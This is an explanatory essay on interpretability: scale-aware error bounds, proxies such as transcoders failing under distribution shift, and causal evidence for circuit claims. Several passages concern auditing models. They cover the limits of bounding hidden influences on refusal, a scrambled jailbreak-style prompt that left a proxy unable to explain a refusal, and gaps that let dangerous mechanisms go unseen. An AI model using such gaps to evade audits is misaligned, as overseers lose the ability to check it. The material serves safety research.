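We first coarse-grain the list by replacing each pair of numbers with their sum, which discards the difference between them. We then rescale by dividing each sum by √2, which restores the original variance, and repeat both steps on the shorter list. In this example, the original numbers have variance 1, an average of 0.01, and a lopsided distribution like that of waiting times, with a skewness (the usual measure of lopsidedness) of 2.

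| Rounds | Original numbers in each sum | Average | Variance | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 10.24 | 1 | 0.002 |

Each round multiplies the average by √2 and divides the skewness by √2. Physicists call a quantity relevant if it grows, irrelevant if it shrinks, and marginal if it stays the same, as the variance does here. At the start, the skewness was the most noticeable thing about the list, and the average looked as small as a rounding error. After 20 rounds, the average is the most noticeable thing and the skewness looks negligible.

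Other starting distributions with the same average and variance lead to the same bell curve, which is a simple case of universality. For example, an untrained network with 1/√N scaling adds up its neurons in this way, so in the infinite-width limit its output follows a bell curve whatever the shape of the distribution of its outgoing weights.

Whether a feature is "irrelevant" still depends on what is being measured. After ten rounds, the bell curve gives almost exactly the right chance of a value more than one standard deviation above average. But the small skewness that remains makes a value more than six standard deviations above average about seven times as likely as the bell curve predicts, so anyone who cares about rare events can't discard the skewness yet.

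Because these numbers don't affect one another, it makes no difference which ones are paired. The choice matters a lot in a magnet, where each atom interacts mainly with its neighbors. Physicists merge neighboring atoms into blocks, which then also interact mainly with their neighbors. If they merged atoms at random, every block would interact with every other and the description would be no simpler. Manohar calls locality the key ingredient of effective theories because it leads to a separation of scales, the condition that changes in the discarded detail can alter the observable only by a small, bounded amount.

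### Scale-aware interpretability

In February 2026, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues proposed bringing this discipline to the study of trained networks in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*. They want interpretability researchers to name the scale they are working at, say what they have discarded, and bound the resulting error, as Fermi's successors can. They don't claim that networks are renormalizable in the physicist's strict sense.

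Greenspan and colleagues distinguish two sorts of cutoff. An implicit cutoff comes from training, because a network of finite size trained on finite data can learn the structure in that data only down to some level of detail. They see signs of this in directions along which activations barely vary, and in sudden drops in the list of a kernel's eigenvalues, which measure how readily a network learns different patterns.

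For very wide networks, theorists can calculate an implicit cutoff. Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, start from the infinite-width limit, where the kernel splits any function into independent patterns, or modes. If mode k has eigenvalue λₖ, a network trained on P examples with noise level κ learns the fraction

λₖ / (λₖ + κ/P)

of that mode. In many real datasets the eigenvalues fall roughly as a power of k. Take λₖ = 1/k², κ = 1 and 10,000 examples. The network then learns 99% of mode 10, half of mode 100 and 1% of mode 1,000. The cutoff is at mode 100, and quadrupling the data moves it to mode 200. But it isn't sharp. The network learns 92% of mode 30 and still learns 10% of mode 300, so there is a wide band of modes that a researcher can neither count on nor ignore.

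Howard, Jefferson and colleagues (2024), in *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes*, had already worked out how to remove the unlearnable modes in this limit. As Greenspan and colleagues explain, each removal slightly changes the noise level in the theory of the remaining modes. The adjusted noise level accounts for the effect of the removed modes, much as Fermi's constant accounts for the effect of the W boson. When the eigenvalues follow a power law, the calculation also recovers known scaling laws. These results are derivations, so they are as certain as their assumptions, mainly that the network is close to the infinite-width limit.

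An explicit cutoff is one that the analyst's tool imposes, such as a dictionary size, a number of clusters or a threshold for the share of variance explained. An entry that responds to scientists in general in a small dictionary may split into separate entries for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer in a larger one. Greenspan and colleagues want the analyst's cutoff to respect the network's own, so it may be coarser but shouldn't produce distinctions that the network never learned, which can easily happen, as the circle with 12 or 24 entries shows.

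For any such scheme, the researcher has to supply a set of features, a scale that orders them from coarse to fine, a cutoff on that scale, an observable, and an error budget. Suppose the researcher wants to simplify a layer of 4,000 activations in a chatbot and predict whether it will refuse a request. The features might be 4,000 perpendicular directions in the space of activations, and the cutoff might keep the first ten. The observable might be the score the network gives to refusing, and the error budget might allow that score to change by 0.1.

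The scheme should return a smaller set of features, a ranking of them by how much they contribute to the observable, and a bound on the influence of everything it dropped. Researchers already get the first of these from existing tools, and sometimes a version of the second. The bound is the new part. Write X for the observable, c for the coarse description and d for the discarded detail. Greenspan and colleagues want to be able to prove that

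|X(c + d) − X(c)| ≤ ε

for every disturbance d confined to the discarded features, including improbable and catastrophic ones. They call this separation of scales. If it held for the chatbot, nothing hidden in the other 3,990 directions could change the refusal score by more than ε, and an auditor could stop looking there.

Greenspan and colleagues present this as a goal and don't prove it for any network. They expect rigorous versions first in toy models and under restricted conditions, and they think a probabilistic version, which allows rare exceptions, is easier to reach than a strict one. They propose building a toy model of renormalization and then a general tool based on it, just as the toy model of superposition led to sparse autoencoders. In the meantime, researchers can test separation of scales by disturbing the discarded directions and measuring how much the observable changes,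 though this covers only the disturbances they try.

### Why 99% of the variance bounds nothing

In the earlier example, the share of variance retained was a useless guide because the output ignored the high-variance activation. It can mislead even when the output uses both activations.

Suppose a layer has two independent activations, u with variance 99 and v with variance 1, and the next layer computes u + 10v. A researcher keeps u, discards v and reports that the description explains 99% of the layer's variance. But u contributes 99 to the variance of the output, while v contributes 10² × 1 = 100, so the description leaves out slightly more than half of the output's variance.

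The 99% depends on how the neurons are scaled, so it isn't a property of the function that the network computes. With linear or ReLU neurons, we can make v ten times larger and reduce its outgoing weight from 10 to 1 without changing any output. But v now has a variance of 100, so keeping u explains only 99/199 of the variance, or just under 50%.

A bound needs two numbers, the size of what the researcher discards and how strongly the rest of the network responds to it. For an output that is a weighted sum, let w be the list of weights on the discarded activations. Then the error is at most

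‖w‖ × ‖d‖

where the bars denote length. Similarly, the standard deviation of the error is at most ‖w‖√V, where V is the total variance discarded. In the example that is 10 × √1 = 10, which happens to be exactly right. To keep the standard deviation under 0.1 while discarding a variance of 1, the researcher would need to know that the outgoing weights have a combined length of at most 0.1.

Most observables aren't weighted sums, because more layers follow. The same bound holds if G replaces ‖w‖, where G is the steepest slope of the observable along any discarded direction, anywhere between the coarse description and the full activations:

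|X(c + d) − X(c)| ≤ G × ‖d‖

Finding a value of G that is both guaranteed and small is difficult. If each of 20 later layers can at most double a disturbance, multiplying the limits gives a guaranteed G of about a million, even if no real input comes close to it. Measuring slopes on sample inputs gives a much smaller number, but without a guarantee. Researchers try to close the gap between the two values with proofs about worst cases.

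The size of d also needs care, because variance is an average. Suppose v is 0 on nearly every input and 100 on one input in 10,000. Its variance is still about 1, but on the rare input v moves the output by 1,000. A bound on the variance therefore supports a claim about typical inputs, but a claim about all inputs requires a limit on the largest value of v.

Small contributions can also add up. Suppose a researcher discards 3,990 directions, each with a standard deviation of 0.01 and an outgoing weight of 1. Each is negligible alone, but their sum has a standard deviation of 0.63 if they vary independently and 39.9 if they all move together. Showing that each discarded direction is unimportant on its own doesn't rule out the second case, which training could produce if coordinated small signals reduced the loss.

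When discarding detail changes the observable, Greenspan and colleagues suggest four possible causes. The researcher may have ordered the features along the wrong scale, put the cutoff in the wrong place, or misjudged how much detail the computation needs. The fourth possibility is a "dangerously irrelevant" feature, which shrinks under coarse-graining but still has a decisive effect on large-scale behavior. In the example with u and v, the ordering was wrong. Ranking the activations by variance multiplied by squared outgoing weight would have put v first.

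### Whether networks have scales and neighbors

Fermi's theory works well for muons because the W boson is 760 times as heavy as the muon. *Renormalization Roadmap* (2025), an earlier version of Greenspan and colleagues' agenda, concedes that networks have no comparable hierarchy of scales separated by many orders of magnitude. They also lack an obvious notion of distance. In a standard fully connected layer, swapping two neurons along with their weights doesn't change what the network computes, so no neuron is next to any other.

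Peraza Coppola and colleagues agree that researchers have no precise notion of scale for networks. In their own equations every mode interacts with every other, so the interactions aren't local. They show that some renormalization methods still work. They can sort disturbances into relevant and irrelevant, though they need an interval where physicists would use a single exponent. They also find a form of universality when there is a lot of data. This refutes the claim that renormalization is impossible without locality. However, their results apply to networks that deviate only slightly from the infinite-width limit, and a language model that has learned features may be far from that limit.

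Another response is to construct a distance, as Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) did in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* for a two-layer network with 500 hidden neurons learning modular addition. They were studying grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and later suddenly begins to generalize. For each pair of neurons, they calculated how strongly the two were coupled, meaning how much rescaling one neuron's weights changes the effect that rescaling the other's has on the loss. They then arranged the neurons in a line so that strongly coupled ones were close together, merged neighbors into pairs, and measured how the couplings changed.

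The average coupling fell steadily with distance along the line, while in a random ordering it stayed flat. But the closest 2.5% of pairs were only 2.1 times as strongly coupled as the farthest 2.5%, which is weak locality by a physicist's standards. A random ordering is also a weak baseline, because the procedure searches for an order that puts strongly coupled neurons together and would produce some decline even if the couplings were random.

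Chen and colleagues obtained two growth rates from the merging step and used them to calculate five exponents that describe how the network behaves around the onset of generalization. Direct measurements agreed with the calculated values to within 10%. This is encouraging, although they fitted several of the direct values over different stretches of training, which left them some choice in the fitting.

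Chen and colleagues summarized the couplings with two numbers, the average strength between nearest neighbors and the average strength between next-nearest neighbors. Differences in these numbers grew by a factor of about 1.6 with each merging, whichever direction they lay in, so both directions were relevant. The experiment supports using renormalization to describe a transition in training, but Chen and colleagues found no detail that a researcher could safely leave out.

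*Fruit of Preterition*, a blog post responding to the agenda, proposes a test for whether a network has separate scales. In the test, a walker steps from one component of the network to another, preferring strong couplings. If the components form tight groups, the walker stays in one group for a long time before crossing to the next. If the slowest patterns in the walk fade by 1% per step and the next slowest fade by half, the slowest last about 100 steps and the next between one and two, so treating each group as a unit loses little. Without such a gap between fading rates, there is no natural place for a cutoff.

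The post offers no results yet, and real networks may well have no gap. The strengths in trained weight matrices tend to decline smoothly as a power law, as the critique of singular learning theory pointed out. Finding no gap would still be useful, because the analyst would then know that any cutoff is their own choice and needs a bound on what it leaves out.

### What justifies a particular cutoff

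A field theorist commenting on *Renormalization Redux*, a post introducing these ideas to AI safety researchers, complained that the post never named its regulator. In physics, a regulator is a method for removing the part of a calculation that causes trouble, such as ignoring all energies above some limit. Physicists then renormalize, adjusting the theory's constants so that the choice of limit no longer affects the predictions. They can justify the limit because they already know that their theory applies only at low energies. The commenter asked what the regulator is for neural networks and what justifies using it.

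The reply was that one possible cutoff is the ratio of depth to width, another comes from the data, and nobody yet understands how the two are related. The objection therefore stands for now, and it is serious because without an independent reason for the cutoff, a researcher can move it until the description looks good.

Another commenter there doubted that a principled choice is possible from inside the network. The obvious thing to measure, the network's prediction of the next token, includes a lot that doesn't matter. If a chatbot wanders off on a tangent and then returns to the subject, a description that omits the tangent may be perfectly good. The commenter also pointed out that a language model adds each token it picks to the text and continues from there, so a small change in the tokens' scores can send the rest of the text in a different direction.

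How small ε must be depends on the gap between the two highest token scores. Suppose the model always picks the token with the highest score, and the top two scores are 5.00 and 4.99. An error of 0.01 in each score can reverse their order, so ε must be less than 0.005, half the gap, to guarantee the same choice. When the gap is 4, an ε of 1 is small enough. A bound on the error in the scores therefore guarantees the same text only as long as the gap at every choice is more than 2ε.

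Nothing in the network determines which observable to preserve, just as nothing in the hydrogen atom determines whether physicists should study its energy levels or its asymmetry under reflection. Greenspan and colleagues therefore have the researcher choose the observable. Once it is fixed, the researcher has a way to justify a cutoff even without a theory of where it should be. They can restore the discarded part, measure how much the observable changes, and try to bound that change. The cutoff is acceptable for that observable if the bound is within the error budget.

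Universality could also fail. Greenspan and colleagues say that networks have no fundamental reason to fall into classes as physical systems do, and that even a coarse description may need a great many features. This would make it harder to learn about all language models from one, but it would barely weaken the claim about separation of scales. A bound on what 3,990 directions can do in one chatbot is useful whether or not any other chatbot resembles it.

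### Whether a short description exists

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a more basic objection. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while a person can grasp perhaps a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte. The article argues that if an explanation a billion times shorter could reproduce the model's behavior, developers could probably have built a vastly smaller model instead. It quotes the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who similarly said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for recognizing pedestrians, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

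This is a convincing argument against short descriptions of everything a model does, and it agrees with what Lillicrap and Kording said about balloons. It is much weaker against a description of one observable. Fermi's theory, for example, gets the muon's lifetime right even though it contains almost nothing about the W boson. The article itself mentions that models often keep the same overall behavior after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that a lot of detail is irrelevant to some observables. It also recommends studying networks from the top down, as meteorologists study weather without following every molecule, which is close to the reasoning behind effective theories.

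The article's other argument is harder to answer. Much of a model's size may exist to handle unusual cases that no simple rule covers. A compressed description loses those cases first, and they are often the dangerous ones. If so, separation of scales may hold for ordinary behavior and fail for the behavior that worries an auditor. A better cutoff wouldn't solve this, because the rare cases would depend on the discarded detail, and any correct bound would have to be large enough to include them.

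Representation engineering, the approach that AI Frontiers prefers, faces the same difficulty. Researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. A researcher who treats one such pattern as the model's honesty also keeps a few directions and discards thousands, and needs a bound on how much the discarded ones can affect the model's behavior.

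## Testing a simplified description on unfamiliar inputs

A pattern of activity that tracks a model's honesty on a thousand test questions may stop tracking it when the questions change, because some of the directions that the simplified description discarded may start to matter. Nobody yet has a useful bound on their influence in a large model, but a researcher can run the simplified description alongside the original on a new kind of input and see where their results differ. People most want a description for unfamiliar inputs, since on familiar ones they can look at what the network did.

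### Making the description run

A description can be tested this way only if it produces outputs. Projections and sparse autoencoders do so when their simplified activations replace the real ones in the network. Even a verbal claim, such as "this head finds the matching bracket", can be written as a short program that replaces the head.

The researcher then needs inputs that differ from those used to build the proxy in one known respect, such as length or language, and a second set of the same kind as the originals. Without the second set, a low score on the new inputs could just mean that the proxy is inaccurate on familiar inputs too.

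The researcher has to compare the outputs of the network and its proxy on each input, because the two can have the same total score and still disagree often. If each answers 75% of questions correctly but they never miss the same one, they disagree on half of the questions. A faithful proxy reproduces the network's mistakes as well as its correct answers. At least one comparison should also be internal, for instance of where an attention head attends, because a proxy can produce the same answer through a different computation.

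There are two ways to run a proxy that replaces several layers. Each replacement layer can receive the original network's activations, which tests it in isolation, or the outputs of earlier replacements, in which case their errors accumulate. Ameisen and colleagues trained their transcoders on the original network's activations, but their full replacement model runs without them, so its later layers receive unfamiliar inputs even when the text is familiar.

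### A network that matches brackets

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) ran this test on networks small enough to understand fairly well. They trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 strings of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. Each layer had one attention head, and the networks represented each position with 32 numbers. A closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open, so only one type is correct. The researchers scored the networks on closing brackets at least 10 positions away from their matching opening brackets.

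| Test set | Difference from the training strings | Accuracy of the original networks |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar structures | Same patterns of opening and closing, different bracket types | 100% |
| New structures | New patterns, nested no deeper than before | Nearly 100% |
| Greater depth | Nesting up to 20 deep | About 75% |

Long strings almost never repeat a pattern by chance, so the familiar set contained only short ones. To separate the effects of novelty and length, Friedman and colleagues divided the strings with new patterns into those with up to 32 brackets and those with more.

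The trained networks resembled an algorithm that people had already written for this task. The first layer computes the depth at each position by counting opening brackets as +1 and closing brackets as −1. The head in the second layer then finds the most recent open bracket at the right depth. An attention head computes a list of numbers called a query for the current position and another list, called a key, for each position it could attend to. It gives more attention to positions whose keys better match the query.

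Friedman and colleagues simplified this step in the second layer in three ways. First, they projected the queries and keys onto the few directions that captured most of their variation in 1,000 training strings. Second, they clustered the queries and keys and replaced each one with the center of its cluster. Third, they used one-hot attention, which puts all of the head's attention on the highest-scoring position and doesn't depend on any data.

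With only four of the 32 dimensions, the projected network made almost exactly the same predictions as the original on familiar structures. On new structures, the original remained almost perfect, but the projected network often disagreed with it. Clustering produced a similar gap, and with both methods the attention patterns also differed more from the original's on new structures. A researcher who tested only familiar structures would have concluded that the other 28 dimensions were irrelevant.

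One-hot attention matched the original network on new structures, both short and long. It failed to match the network only at greater depth, where it was slightly more accurate.

### Why a proxy can do worse or better than the original

The projection kept the directions that mattered most in strings no more than 10 deep. An eight-dimensional version did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original network often still succeeded. On new structures, the simplified versions tended to attend too far back, by an even number of positions. This suggests that they preserved whether a depth was odd or even but lost some of the finer information about depth. The original network represents the odd-even distinction strongly, and the distinction is useful because the number of brackets between two partners is always even.

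Friedman and colleagues suggest that also fitting the projection to deeper strings might close part of the gap. This may not close the whole gap, because a feature can matter for generalization but account for little of the variation.

One-hot attention errs in the other direction because it removes one of the network's weaknesses. An ordinary head divides its attention among positions in proportion to e raised to the power of their scores. If the right bracket scores 6 points higher than each of 50 wrong ones, it gets e⁶/(e⁶ + 50), or 89%, of the attention. If its lead shrinks to 3 points, it gets only 29%. One-hot attention gives it 100% in both cases. In deep strings, the original network sometimes gave the right bracket the highest score and still failed, because too much attention went to other positions.

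An auditor who relied on the projection would underestimate how far the network's ability extends, while one who relied on one-hot attention would overestimate its reliability. A verbal summary can mislead even more. "It counts the depth and matches the last open bracket" describes a program that is right at any depth, so its output would differ from the original network's on about a quarter of the closing brackets in the deep test.

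Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with computer code. They trained four-layer transformers, with four heads per layer, to predict the next character in Java functions nested up to three deep. They projected the queries and keys of one head at a time and counted how often this left the model's correct predictions unchanged. Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which the networks had not seen in training. Agreement was not visibly lower on more deeply nested Java, perhaps because the surrounding text in human-written code also indicates which bracket comes next.

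The gap was largest for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function. In one case, reducing a single head from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in an unfamiliar language. That head appears to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. Spaces and keywords, which depend more on nearby characters, showed smaller gaps. An average over all characters would have overstated how well the proxy copied names.

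These are small networks, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time. They expect that simplifying a whole circuit could cause larger gaps.

### How closely proxies match language models

Researchers who build proxies for language models usually replace much more than one head. The largest replacement model that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer language model matched that model's most likely token on 50% of varied prompts, excluding easy cases. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a proxy of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on prompts from a narrow set of memory tasks. The prompts differ too much for the two figures to be used to rank the proxies. The paper also concludes from its high figure that a poor proxy can't be the reason one kind of circuit is missing at that size. That goes too far, because the proxy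 could predict the same tokens without using the original model's circuit.

Checking only whether the simplified description and the original model agree on the most likely token misses changes in all the other probabilities, which the loss takes into account. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weight matrices of a 67-million-parameter language model into 38,912 simple pieces, about 10,000 of which ended up in use. For each token, a second network estimates which pieces the model needs, on average about 205. If the estimates are right, removing the other pieces in any combination should leave the output nearly unchanged.

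| Pieces kept | Loss | Share of the original's training needed to reach that loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces, plus random fractions of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Needed pieces only | 2.94 | 12% |

The last column looks much worse than the loss because the loss falls slowly late in training. The final 18% of the original's training lowered its loss by only about 0.01.

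Bushnaq and colleagues call good reconstruction necessary but not sufficient, and they also searched for the most damaging way to remove the supposedly unneeded pieces. They measured the damage by the KL divergence, which is zero when two models assign identical probabilities, and it rose from 0.83 after 20 search steps to 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. They don't think a decomposition should withstand every such search. Still, the claim that the model doesn't need these pieces covers every combination of removals, and random removals made that claim look much more reliable than it is.

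Ameisen and colleagues' single-prompt proxies include correction terms that guarantee their outputs match the model's, so comparing outputs does not test them. A better measure is the share of influence from input to output that bypasses the corrections. In one of their examples, that share was 61% with their cross-layer transcoder and 37% with transcoders that each covered a single layer.

That share can collapse on unusual inputs. Ameisen and colleagues examined a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, that the model refused. Almost everything their proxy showed for the scrambled words was correction terms, so they couldn't trace what had caused the refusal. This didn't surprise them, because the prompt was so unlike ordinary text. It is discouraging for auditors, though, because attempts to get around a model's safeguards often look like this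 prompt. The correction terms at least make the failure visible, whereas a proxy without them would have produced an answer with no sign of a problem.

They also disturbed the same features in the proxy and in the original and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. The differences then grew considerably from layer to layer. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes more generally that influences calculated through a transcoder are properties of the transcoder. These influences describe the original only as far as the two agree, and the method gives no bound on how the transcoder's error affects them.

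### What a shift does to a dictionary

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders learn their dictionaries from a particular sample of activations, and different text can make a network use different directions. Two dimensions are enough to calculate the cost. Suppose a layer's activations vary mostly along one line on the training text, and a researcher keeps only that line. On new text the variance is 9 along the main line and 1 across it, but the main line has turned by an angle θ. Projecting onto the old line now loses

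1 + 8 sin²θ

out of a total variance of 10. That is 10% if the line hasn't turned, 12% after a turn of 10 degrees and 30% after a turn of 30 degrees.

*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proved a similar result for any number of dimensions. The extra variance lost lies between two fixed multiples of the squared distance between the directions the dictionary covers and those the network now uses. The proof concerns the variance of the activations and doesn't bound the effect on the network's output.

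One study tested dictionaries for GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B on web text newer than the models' training data, on financial filings, and on prompts designed to induce false statements. Each test compared the old dictionary with a repaired one. The repair rotates the dictionary toward the directions in use and then refits it, without changing which features are active or how strongly. It needs about 2,000 unlabeled activations and takes less than three seconds.

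On the prompts designed to induce false statements, replacing GPT-2's activations with the old transcoder's output changed the loss by 0.047, while using the repaired transcoder's output changed it by 0.0014. For Pythia the improvement was much smaller, from 0.035 to 0.028. An explanation can change more than these modest differences in loss suggest. On a prompt where GPT-2 predicts "American", Lim and colleagues measured how strongly the same three features favored nationality words over other words. The result was −0.55 with the old dictionary and +1.39 with the repaired one, so a researcher using the old dictionary would have concluded that these features worked against the answer.

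A repaired dictionary is a new proxy, so the researcher has to test it on inputs that were not used in the repair. The labels need checking too, because a feature that is active on the same inputs as before may now have a different effect.

### When internal and output measures disagree

Lim and colleagues also tried the rotation without the refit. This aligned the dictionary perfectly with the directions in use, but removing the 32 most important features then had less effect on GPT-2's output. Their score for that effect, where higher is better, fell from 0.74 to 0.44. The complete repair raised the score to 0.96 but left the alignment slightly imperfect, so choosing a dictionary by alignment alone would have meant choosing the worse one.

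In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found another disagreement. They compared transcoders with a cruder proxy that keeps only each layer's most active neurons and passes the result through one trained linear map. On Google's Gemma 3 4B, the proxy reconstructed the layers' outputs much less accurately than the transcoders did, but the model's predictions stayed closer to the original's with the proxy than with the transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct does not affect behavior.

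The comparison somewhat favors the neurons, because the linear map was trained partly to match the original's predictions, while transcoders are usually trained only to reconstruct each layer. Bushnaq and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when their method clearly beat transcoders with each using its usual training objective, but lost its advantage when both had the same one. The transcoders, unlike their method, had overfitted to whichever objective they were trained on. A fair test of a proxy should therefore include a measure it wasn't trained to do well on.

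Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, a note he calls very preliminary, shows how a proxy can fit its data using a mechanism that the original lacks. The original network takes the absolute value of each number in a list separately. One list, which starts with three 1s and is otherwise zero, appears repeatedly in the training data. The transcoder, which serves as the proxy, learns a special feature for that list because one active feature is sparser than three.

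We can build a simplified proxy for a network that copies three inputs between 0 and 1 to its outputs. The proxy has one feature per input, such as ReLU(x₁ − x₂/2 − x₃/2), and a fourth feature, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), that adds its value to all three outputs.

| Input | Original's output | Proxy's output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |

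If the data contain only single active inputs and the repeated list, the proxy is perfect on all the data and uses one feature each time, but it fails on the first pair it is given.

A researcher could have found the problem without a pair. Lowering the first entry of (1, 1, 1) to 0.9 changes only the first output of the original but all three outputs of the proxy. Olah proposes training transcoders to match the original's responses to small changes as well as its outputs, and in the toy problem this removed the special feature. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared such responses in Gemma 3 4B and found that the transcoder agreed with the original mostly through features that closely copy a single neuron.

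Barez and colleagues call the general difficulty the proxy fidelity problem. A proxy may contain features and circuits that the original lacks, and may lack ones that the original has, so failing to find a dangerous mechanism in the proxy is poor evidence that the original lacks it. They suggest interchange interventions as one remedy. In the bracket example, a researcher would run the network on two strings, copy the internal representation of depth from the second run into the first, and do the same in the proxy. If depth plays the same role in the network and the proxy, both should now look for a bracket at the second string's depth. They would also welcome a theorem that limits how much the proxy's internal computation can differ from the original's for a given quality of reconstruction.

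### Choosing the inputs and interpreting a pass

If a proxy passes, the researcher can claim that it predicts the chosen observable at the measured rate on inputs that differ from the familiar ones in the way tested. The claim doesn't automatically extend to other differences. For example, one-hot attention passed on new structures of every length tested, but those results didn't reveal its problems with depth. Agreement on outputs also doesn't rule out other circuits that would fit equally well.

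Developers rarely know what inputs a deployed model will receive, so they need another way to choose which distribution shifts to test. The simplification itself is a good guide to which inputs are most likely to make the proxy fail. For a projection, these are inputs with large activations in the discarded directions. For one-hot attention, they are inputs where the two highest scores are close, and for a proxy with frozen attention patterns, they are inputs that would change where the heads attend. A pass on such inputs is stronger evidence for the proxy than many passes on inputs where the omitted part had no effect.

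Another way is to look for places where the original model changes its method. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, gave Gemma 2 2B addition problems in which each number had one to eight digits, making 64 combinations of lengths. For each combination, Sun ranked about 79,000 connections by how much removing each one affected the model's performance, then compared the rankings. The combinations fell into roughly five groups. Problems with the longer number first were in different groups from those with the longer number second, and swapping the numbers sometimes changed the accuracy by more than 20%. A researcher who had worked out the circuit from one kind of problem might not think to test the other, because swapping the numbers doesn't change the answer. The grouping is only a guide, since it depends on how similar two rankings must be to count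 as the same. At a looser threshold, all 64 combinations formed one group.

Researchers won't think of every difference to test in advance. Friedman and colleagues give an example from neuroscience, where researchers long studied the retina using simple bars and grids. Using more natural images, researchers later found cells that respond only when an object moves differently from its background, which no test with a single moving grid could have uncovered. It therefore helps to test varied, realistic inputs as well as artificial ones that isolate a single change.

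Testing can also continue after deployment. The shift that Lim and colleagues measure depends only on activations, not correct answers, so a developer can compute it on live inputs and compare it with the shifts in the original tests. If the new shift is larger than any of those, or in a different direction, the tests the proxy passed earlier no longer support relying on it, and the developer has to test again on the new inputs.

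## Checking whether the evidence singles out one explanation

A developer who keeps retesting a proxy on live inputs learns whether its predictions still hold, but a different proxy might have passed all the same tests. If so, the tests support only what the two proxies have in common.

A network small enough to check by hand shows how this happens. It takes two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1:

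h₁ = ReLU(A + B)

h₂ = ReLU(A + B − ½)

output = 3h₁ − 4h₂

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

XOR means "A or B, but not both", so a researcher might look for one neuron that computes OR and another that computes AND. Each neuron here can take three values, and the researcher has to decide which count as "on". If h₁ is on whenever it is positive and h₂ is on only at 1.5, then h₁ computes OR and h₂ computes AND. If h₁ is on only at 2 and h₂ is on whenever it is positive, then h₁ computes AND and h₂ computes OR. Both interpretations fit every activation and output.

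A quantity is identifiable if the evidence, together with stated assumptions, allows only one value for it. Answers that fit the evidence equally well form an equivalence class. If we assume that each neuron stands for one logic gate, the two interpretations above form an equivalence class. The algorithm, "OR but not AND", is identifiable because both interpretations include it, but the neuron that computes OR is not.

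More observations can't settle this because the table already covers every input, so we need to interfere with the network. Suppose we give it two 1s but replace h₁ with 1, the value it has when only one input is 1. The output becomes 3 − 6 = −3, which counts as 0 if we treat outputs above ½ as 1. On the first interpretation, OR and AND are both still on, so the output should be 0, which it is. On the second, the swap turns AND off and leaves OR on, so the output should be 1. The first interpretation also predicts the result of every other swap of this kind, but the second doesn't.

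### Three rungs of evidence

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged causal questions on a ladder with three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the ladder to interpretability. Its running example is a chatbot that refuses harmful requests unless a user finds a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets around the chatbot's safeguards.

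| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do some activations predict whether the model refuses? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often it refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the only refusal mechanism, or the change will work on new jailbreaks |
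| Counterfactual | On one prompt where a jailbreak worked, what change would have made the model refuse? | This change would have caused refusal on that run | The same change will work on other prompts |

Evidence from one rung of the causal ladder can't establish a claim on a higher one. For example, a layer's activations might predict refusal perfectly without causing it, because an earlier layer that detects violent vocabulary affects both. Changing the later layer's activations and checking whether the model still refuses would reveal this.

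The third rung seems easier to reach for networks than for patients, because a researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed, whereas nobody can give one patient both the drug and the placebo. The researcher still has to specify what else stays fixed during the rerun, since later layers in a transformer respond to the change and some may compensate for it.

Evidence of the right kind can still support more than one explanation. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) puts this as "validation is not identification". If intervening on a set of components restores a behavior, those components are sufficient under the conditions tested. Calling them "the mechanism" also claims that no other set would be sufficient.

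Joshi and colleagues also measured how often published wording goes beyond the evidence. They collected 186 claims from 50 papers about the internals of models. Under human oversight, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rated which rung each claim's method can reach and which rung its wording implies. Of the 185 claims with usable ratings, 99 (53.5%) were worded on a higher rung than their method can reach, 23 of them by two rungs. In a typical case, researchers state that a model "encodes" a concept because a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, predicts the concept well.

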